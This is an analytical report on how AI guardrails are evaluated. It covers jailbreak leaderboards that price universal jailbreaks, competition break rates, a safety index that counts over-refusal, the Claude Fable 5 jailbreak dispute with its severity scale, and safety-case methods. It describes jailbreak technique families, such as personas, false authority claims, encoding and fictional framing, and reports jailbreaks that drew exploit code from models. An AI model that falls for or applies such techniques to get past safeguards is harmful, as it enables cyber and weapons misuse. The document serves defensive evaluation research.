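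Karne attributes the overlap to both the guards and the target model treating blunt language as a sign of harm. When he changed a guard's activations to resemble those for blunt requests, without changing the text, the share of answered requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Training the guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness raised the share of answered requests it detected from 24% to 89%, measured on requests not used in training. But it then wrongly flagged 9% of harmless prompts containing words such as "kill", up from 0.4%.

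### Separating the two from outside

An evaluator who runs the whole system can easily tell whether a refusal came from the guardrail or the model, but outsiders often see only that the system refused. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent protein-design questions to 19 models, all through companies' online services. They treat the refusal rates as results for each service as a whole, because a refusal could come from the model's training or from a filter around the model.

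Some providers mark refusals that come from a guardrail. Anthropic's service, for example, returns a special code when a classifier stops an answer, according to its developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*. Where there is no such marker, timing and wording can help identify these refusals. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) used such signals to distinguish guardrail blocks from the model's own refusals, with an average F1 of 98 out of 100.

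Hidden filters can also distort the unguarded baseline. When Zhang and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests disguised as code, Anthropic's own filter returned empty answers to 82% to 93% of them, even with no added defence. The judge counted these as refusals, so the unguarded baseline already included a guardrail's refusals. The team avoided this problem by calculating the guardrail's share of refusals on open-weight models that they ran themselves.

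## Ranking deployed systems by the cost of breaking them

Customers and regulators who compare commercial AI systems usually can't switch off a company's hidden filters to see what each part contributes, but they can attack each system as a whole and measure how hard it is to break. FAR.AI did this with systems from four companies in June and July 2026 and expressed the results in dollars. Its launch post of 29 July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that companies usually compare a model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor, so outsiders learn little about how the model compares with a rival's. That comparison matters because an attacker whom one system refuses can try another.

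### Building 1,500 attacks from 67 techniques

The attacks in the *AI Security Leaderboard* combine techniques from a set of 67, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside an unfinished fictional document. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. Another 17 change the request's form by encoding the text or turning it into an image, and the remaining six are follow-up messages. FAR.AI allowed at most one change of form per attack, which still left more than 100 million combinations.

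FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. None of these combinations adapts to the system under test, and even the follow-up messages stay the same whatever the system replies. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because running them for so many combinations and goals would cost too much, though it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust systems.

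The 360 harmful goals are split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are requests for technical information that has little legitimate use, however they are worded, and half state a harmful aim openly. Outside experts reviewed the technical half and disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge.

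Trying every attack on every goal and system would take 2.16 million attempts, so FAR.AI tested the attacks in three stages, separately for each system and domain:

1. It tried each attack on eight goals and kept the attack if it succeeded on at least four.
2. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. It ran the survivors on all 72 goals. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that system and domain.

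### Results from July 2026

The table gives the number of attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| System | Week of testing | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 July | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
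| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All these figures apply to the systems as they were that summer, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

The $58 reported for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain. The launch post wrongly describes the attack as working in every domain tested, but FAR.AI found no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology. It found none for Gemini there either.

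The judge may be part of the reason, since it missed a third of successful jailbreaks in biology. An attack that worked on all 72 biological goals would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. If the judge's errors were random, such an attack would count as universal less than one time in ten. The real chance is probably higher, since a judge is more likely to miss vague answers than detailed ones, and ten attacks passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But finding no universal attacks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the judge missed far fewer successful jailbreaks.

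Another measurement suggests that companies do guard better against biological requests than against other requests. FAR.AI sent the same goals without a jailbreak and counted how many requests each service rejected before the model generated anything. All four services rejected at least 80% of the biological requests. Outside biology, Gemini rejected at most 3% in any set and Grok at most 39%. Claude Fable 5 rejected every request in every domain. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected few chemistry requests at this stage, but it had no universal jailbreak in that domain, so other safeguards must have stopped the attacks.

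The expert did far better than random search. In a set half the size, the share of attacks that were universal was 12 times as high for Grok and 26 times as high for Gemini. The expert relied on a few techniques that tend to work. The core techniques are mostly forms of social pressure, and disguising the text adds only a little, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave.

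FAR.AI infers that the expert improved attacks on the same weaknesses that random search found, because the two searches' success rates rose and fell together across domains for both Grok and Gemini. But both searches used the same 67 techniques, so some agreement is to be expected. An expert free to invent new techniques might find different weaknesses.

### How a success frequency becomes a price

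The costs for Grok and Gemini in the table come from a simple division. FAR.AI took what it had spent on access to each system during the random search and divided it by the number of universal jailbreaks. Working backwards, it spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, or $3.65 and $5.00 per attack tried. So

average cost = cost per attack tried / share of attacks that are universal

This is $3.65 / 0.063, or $58, for Grok and $5.00 / 0.018, or $278, for Gemini. Gemini's figure rests on only 18 successes, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about $180 to $440. Grok's runs from about $46 to $74.

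FAR.AI also calculates a second cost, which reflects that a real attacker can stop after finding one universal jailbreak but must first check that it works reliably. The calculation assumes that the attacker tries candidates in random order, each on eight goals. If at least four attempts succeed, the attacker tests that candidate further, for 103 attempts in total, and stops at the first candidate that passes this longer test. A candidate with a true success rate of 75% has a 5% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 85% has an 80% chance.

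Let c be the average price of one attempt, N the number of candidates, s a candidate's chance of passing the short test and q its chance of passing the long one. Then

cost = c × (8 + 95 × average s) × N / (sum of s × q) × R

The part in brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. N divided by the sum is the average number of candidates the attacker has to try, and R is a correction for similar attacks. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of 1,000 candidates pass the short test, and ten are certain to pass both tests. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate on average and tries 100 candidates, so the cost before the correction is about $64.

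To calculate R, FAR.AI measures the overlap between each pair of attacks: the number of techniques that both use, divided by the number that either uses. It ignores techniques that appear in every candidate. If n successful attacks have equal weight and every pair has overlap r, the correction simplifies to

R = 1 + (n − 1)r

For ten attacks, R is 1 if they are completely different and 10 if they are identical, in which case they count as only one attack. With an overlap of 0.2, R is 2.8, and the cost in the example rises from $64 to about $179.

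This correction is hard to justify in a forecast of spending, because an attacker who picks candidates at random will find one of ten near-identical jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones. R is more useful as a sign of how many separate weaknesses a system has, which matters to a developer who could block ten similar jailbreaks with one fix.

The second measure gives these costs for July 2026:

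| System | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

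FAR.AI got the same order of systems under every set of assumptions it tried, but the order of domains changes with the measure. By simple division, cyber was the cheapest domain to break on Grok, at $24 per universal jailbreak. By the second measure, it was the most expensive of the four domains that broke. This may be because the cyber jailbreaks were more alike, or because more of them barely passed the success threshold.

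### The $14,000 lower bound

If no candidate succeeds, the sum is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so FAR.AI replaces the sum with 3, as in the earlier zero-break calculation. For 1,000 candidates, this assumes at most three in 1,000 are universal, so a random search would need at least 333 candidates on average.

The result is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If exactly three in 1,000 candidates worked, half of all random searches would succeed within 231 candidates, which would cost about $9,800. The bound applies only to random search through this set of techniques.

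The $14,200 bound is the same for all four systems, although by FAR.AI's formula it should depend on the price of an attempt, which differs between companies. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the short test and makes 103 attempts with every candidate. When almost no candidate passes the short test, that attacker should pay nearly 13 times as much as one who uses it. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who skips the test, the bound for the attacker who uses it would be about $1,100. It is safer to treat $14,200 as a rough cut-off than as an estimate for any one system.

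The launch post's claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold depends on this figure, but the evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted these attacks better does not. If either had been as vulnerable as Gemini, the chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 independent random attacks would have been less than one in a million. The attacks aren't fully independent because they share techniques, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

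### Breaks per attempt and private test items

The security firm Gray Swan publishes a different kind of ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It covers 54 models in its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chemical and biological success rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

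Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. In the competition of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These rates average over people with very different skills. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The competition also counts each message as an attempt, so a successful conversation that takes ten messages to get one break has a rate of 10%.

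Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data, which addresses the contamination that Young suspected. But outsiders then can't check whether the items are realistic or correctly labeled. The items also don't stay fully secret when someone tests a closed model, because the model runs on its developer's servers and the developer receives every prompt.

*FORTRESS* (2025), a test of safeguards against threats to national security and public safety, has both a public and a private set of prompts. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public one was probably trained on it.

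### Counting harmless requests

Neither FAR.AI's costs nor Gray Swan's break rates include harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect result on both. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that includes them. The company, which compares AI models, combined four public tests with one of its own that uses common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses, which counts for more, and the share of harmless requests it answers. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones.

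*FORTRESS*, one of the four public tests, shows how much the weight can matter. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless version. The table uses its scores for four models from 2025, all now outdated. We calculated the combined scores, which are not the index's own, by subtracting each original score from 100 and averaging the results.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Combined, equal weights | Combined, 75% weight on risk |
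|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 41.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score, but o1 ranks first when both kinds of error count equally. Claude ranks first only when risk makes up more than about 69% of the score. Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, which makes weighting refusals heavily easier to defend.

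### Why the rankings can disagree

The three designs differ in at least four ways.

| | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Fixed techniques, combined at random or by an expert | Competitors, and tests that use attacks from competitions | Plain requests and common jailbreak techniques |
| Unit of success | One attack that works on 75% of a domain's goals | One successful attempt | One harmful request that the model doesn't refuse |
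| Harmless requests | Not tested | Not part of the break rate | Part of the score |
| Open-weight models | Not on the July leaderboard | Included | Run without safety classifiers |

Changing only how success is counted can reverse a ranking. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on two systems. On the first, ten attacks work on every goal and the other 990 never work. On the second, every attack works on 5% of goals. The first system looks safer by Gray Swan's measure, because 1% of attempts succeed, compared with 5% on the second. But the second looks safer by FAR.AI's measure, because only the first has universal jailbreaks. An attacker who needs answers to many related questions would find the first system much more useful, while one who needs a single answer and doesn't mind retrying may prefer the second.

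Repeating a request also raises the chance that an agent complies at least once. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, put 735 dangerous requests to AI agents running on 15 open-weight models and ran each request five times. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report of 4 December, the agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, but complied at least once with 28.8% of requests. If every run had an independent 15% chance of compliance, that second figure would have been about 56%, so the agents must have complied repeatedly with some requests and almost never with others.

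Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters there, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The difference between one company's closed model and another's open-weight model therefore reflects any filters around the closed model as well as the models themselves. Omitting the classifiers is realistic for an attacker who downloads the weights, since nobody can force that person to use them, but less realistic for users of a company's chatbot that runs the same open-weight model behind a guardrail.

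FAR.AI's July leaderboard avoids this mismatch by covering only closed systems, but that leaves out some of the easiest targets. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), published on 11 May, reported that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes. If attackers move to the weakest available system, as the launch post argues, a ranking of closed systems alone can't show how cheaply they could get help.

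### A minimum standard

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a system must withstand the techniques in the toolkit, and readily discoverable combinations of them, when an attacker uses them to seek practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI chose attacks that developers can stop with publicly described defences that other companies already use. It recommends combining several of these defences, including input and output filters, probes on the model's activations, and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

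The ranking is open to criticism because its toolkit is fixed. NIST argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers look for new methods and tailor them to their targets. It recommends red-teaming competitions for this reason. For example, UK AISI's automated search produced a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2026, while FAR.AI's static attacks found none for Claude Fable 5 in July. The two tests covered different versions, so the results don't contradict each other, but FAR.AI explicitly excluded UK AISI's method.

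FAR.AI replies that it is testing whether systems meet a minimum standard. A system that fails has weaknesses that its developer could have fixed with known methods, but passing doesn't rule out other weaknesses. This answer works well for separating acceptable from unacceptable systems, but less well for ranking them, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed and the results can't show which is harder to break.

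The dollar figures cover access to the systems but not the time spent building the toolkit, and FAR.AI gives no cost for the expert's search. Someone without the toolkit would have to build one or find another method, so $58 understates their cost. A skilled attacker who already had it would need to try far fewer combinations than the random search did. FAR.AI says in the launch post that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't a market price. The figures also don't measure whether the answers were accurate, which FAR.AI's judge didn't check, or how much harm those answers could do.

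### Evaluators' ties to developers

All three evaluators have ties to the companies whose models they rank, or to other companies in the industry. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes working with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises testing services to leading AI developers. The tracker also includes results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL that carries Gray Swan's product name, Cygnet. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make models, and with support from Gray Swan and other companies.

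None of this shows that an evaluator favoured a client, but a relationship between the two can affect a ranking even if everyone is honest. A developer that has fixed the weaknesses one evaluator reported will tend to do better on that evaluator's next test, especially if the test uses similar attacks. FAR.AI sends developers an unredacted report so that they can fix what it found. This is good for security, but it makes later results on the same techniques less informative about other attacks. Government bodies, AI safety institutes and established security researchers can also request the report, so people without a stake in the ranking can check the jailbreaks behind it.

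## The Fable 5 jailbreak dispute and the grading of severity

FAR.AI and Gray Swan count a successful jailbreak the same way no matter how much the answer would help a criminal. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous, and then worked with several partners on a scale for grading how serious a jailbreak is.

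### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
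| 12 June | The US government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

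Other accounts differ slightly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the period down to two weeks, but the controls lasted 18 days and the public went without Fable 5 for about 19. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the recipients approved on 26 June as government organisations, while Anthropic's wording would also cover companies.

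### What each side said

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic, the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to break into software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's finding had alarmed the Commerce Department. Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, a compilation of press reports, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the information could help with cyberattacks. It also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*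 says Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 would return to general release.

Anthropic called the issue narrow from the start. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Anthropic said on 12 June it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

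Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that their talks had produced "significant progress". When the controls ended, he said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These official remarks contain no technical detail, so most of what is publicly known about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that it was minor.

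### Bypassing a safeguard

Both sides agreed that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. They disagreed about how much danger lay behind it.

Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

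Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests within the safety margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor, including Amazon's.

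The demonstration code makes that judgement debatable. In a more detailed post soon afterwards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as creating ransomware
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which professionals also do when they test a client's security
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find
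- benign uses, such as debugging.

Anthropic intends to block the first two categories. Finding the vulnerabilities would belong in the low-risk category if other tools could find them too, but exploit development belongs in the high-risk category. Anthropic may be right, because a demonstration can fall well short of a usable attack. Still, another assessor could reasonably have graded that case more severely.

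On 9 June, Xander Davies, who leads red teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had separately made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within hours, they had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes also worked for several steps of malicious tool use. This progress is consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but malicious tool use sounds more serious than routine defensive work. SiliconANGLE reported that it was unclear whether the finding had influenced the US order.

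### Capability that other models lacked

Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities to find out whether the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Many weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already do. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because the technique might have worked on harder problems that the researchers didn't try. A more direct test would check whether the jailbreak lets Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but doesn't describe such a test.

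It also doesn't report how many attempts the weaker models needed or how much information its testers gave them. A flaw is much easier to find when testers specify which part of the program contains it than when the model has to search the whole program.

### Whether others could have used it

There is less evidence on how widely others could have used the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had found it by the third day after release, but Amazon belongs to Project Glasswing and may have had earlier access to the model. Anthropic doesn't say how much skill the technique required or how reliably it worked.

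Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform against an attacker who adapts. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in mid-July, but it tested the model after this update, so its result doesn't apply to the June version.

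The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could find the same vulnerabilities, so a user might still get the information. This fits Anthropic's view that the information was low-risk, but it also means that blocking the technique 99% of the time may have prevented very little harm.

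### How the severity scale works

Anthropic argues that the dispute was harder to resolve because governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action. It outlined a severity framework on 30 June and soon published a fuller draft, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are helping to develop the framework.

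The draft's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, numbered from 0 to 4. CJS-0 is for findings that are only informational, and the levels above it are low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
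- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily attackers can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

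If capability gain is 0, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level if they think the scores understate the risk, but can't lower it. For example, they might raise it because the output is especially dangerous, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or combining the jailbreak with other known ones increases the risk.

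### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used logging software.

In the first version, the jailbreak happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The capability gain is above zero, so the assessor goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only that flaw, its breadth is 0. Ease and discoverability depend on how much prompting skill the technique takes and who knows about it. After adding the scores, the assessor can still raise the severity level under the draft because the flaw is new, critical, hard to find and in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

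In the second version, the same jailbreak produces the same model behavior, but it happens today, when Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. Unlike in the first version, the capability gain for attackers is 0, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of how broad, easy or well known the technique is.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that it provided nothing beyond what other models offered. If an assessor gave it even one point for capability gain, the other three axes would count too. Most of the dispute over its severity would therefore be about whether its capability gain score was zero.

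### Why success rates and severity can disagree

Suppose testers try 100 attacks on each of two systems. Ten succeed on system A, all rated CJS-1, and one succeeds on system B, rated CJS-4. Anthropic designed the scale for individual jailbreaks rather than whole systems, but a tester could extend it by giving each level a weight, for example four times that of the level below.

| | System A | System B |
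|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 10 at CJS-1 | 1 at CJS-4 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 1% |
| Weight per success | 1 | 64 |
| Total severity | 10 | 64 |

Attacks succeed against system B a tenth as often as against the other system, but its severity total is more than six times as high. Whether its total is higher depends on the weights. If each level counts k times as much as the one below, system B's total is k³, which exceeds the other system's 10 only when k is above about 2.15. If its one success were CJS-3 instead, k would have to be above about 3.2. Anthropic's "several times" is too vague to settle such comparisons, so a tester who combines severity scores should publish the weights.

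However, severity can't replace the success rate, because a severity score alone doesn't show how many attacks testers tried. A system can have no known severe jailbreaks simply because nobody has tested it properly.

### From one company's draft to an industry scale

Security teams grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The security company 0din.ai modelled its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* partly on CVSS, to rank jailbreak methods by how well they work and how much risk they pose.

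Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers which lessons from CVSS and two other systems, EPSS and SSVC, could apply to Anthropic's draft. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to respond. The CJS scale combines in one number how much harm a jailbreak could do (capability gain and breadth) and how soon someone might use it (ease and discoverability).

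*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. Its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's axes. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members had agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, which can include jailbreaks. A common scale could help them decide which reports to deal with first.

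### Objections and replies

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to grade them leniently. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and his co-authors write that AI companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. An industry-wide severity scale doesn't remove this conflict of interest if companies still score jailbreaks of their own models.

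The rule against lowering a provisional level limits a developer's discretion, but the developer could still choose low scores on the four axes. Outside assessors would be a stronger check. Anthropic has promised US government testers early access to some models and their safeguards, and says it will share new safeguards so that others can test them independently. It could also ask those testers to score each jailbreak before they see Anthropic's score.

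The scores are also partly subjective, since people may disagree about whether an output "significantly accelerates" an expert. Anthropic accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect, but thinks an approximate common scale is still useful for communication. Its partners could measure how often scorers disagree by having several people score the same jailbreaks independently. Disagreements between 0 and 1 on capability gain would matter most, because a 0 ends the scoring.

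Adding the axis scores can also give odd results. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a well-known trick that helps attackers only slightly could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret technique that gives expert-level help with one vulnerability could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. The secret technique could do far more damage if it leaked, and the draft relies on an assessor's judgement to raise its severity level. Fixing the well-known trick first may still be sensible, because people can use it immediately.

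The most difficult objection is that comparing a jailbroken model with other tools can understate the jailbreak's severity. Suppose two companies' models can both find a kind of vulnerability once jailbroken, and no other tool can. Each company could give the jailbreak of its own model a capability gain of 0 because the other company's model provides the same help. Fixing one model would leave attackers with the other, but fixing both would remove the capability. The same problem arises in an ablation when two filters catch the same attacks.

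Anthropic replies that severity should measure what attackers gain under current conditions, which is why the Log4Shell example scores zero today. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. But a CJS-0 bypass can still matter when judging a guardrail, because the same gap could expose something more dangerous in the developer's next model.

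## Why guardrail evaluations are often incomplete

In February 2025, more than a year before the dispute over Fable 5, the UK's AI Security Institute published a process for turning test results into decisions. Most of the evaluations described so far cover only the third step of that process.

### From a requirement to a decision

The process has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
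2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.
3. Gather evidence from red teaming, fixed tests and automated attacks, and have outsiders produce or review some of it.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

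An attack success rate of 5% isn't enough to decide whether to release a model unless someone has set a maximum acceptable rate and explained it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that setting such limits would make decisions about release and access more transparent.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole process for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Its main claim in this example is that the assistant doesn't add more than a set amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

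A red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots requests answered against time spent for each tester. The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The main test replaces bans with a time penalty, whose size depends on how hard a second team finds it to get around a ban.

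The developer then converts time into risk. Let r be the number of harmful requests, Q the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) the days it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The model assumes that safeguards delay a novice without changing what the answers are worth:

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 200 answers from an assistant and then has a 10% chance of success. At ten answers a day, this takes 20 days without safeguards, or 100 days if evading the safeguards adds 80. Of 100 novices who try each year, 50 would persist for 20 days but only two for 100 days. Assuming that nobody succeeds before getting all 200 answers or improves their chances by continuing afterward, the expected number of successes is 5 a year without safeguards and 0.2 with them. If 0.1 a year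 would have occurred without the assistant, the guarded assistant adds 0.1. The developer multiplies that increase by the damage per success and compares the result with the threshold.

The red team keeps working after release. The developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month of a forecast that risk will cross the threshold. In a simulation with example values, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. That response would be too slow for harm that someone could cause within days.

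The weak point is the inputs, because experts have to estimate how many people would try, how patient they are and how much damage they could do. Clymer and colleagues describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. In the example above, if four novices rather than two would persist for 100 days, the added risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3 successes a year. Still, critics can see that assumption and dispute it, which they can't do when a developer publishes only an attack success rate.

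### The cost of testers and repeated runs

Few organisations can afford the evidence that such a case needs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million.

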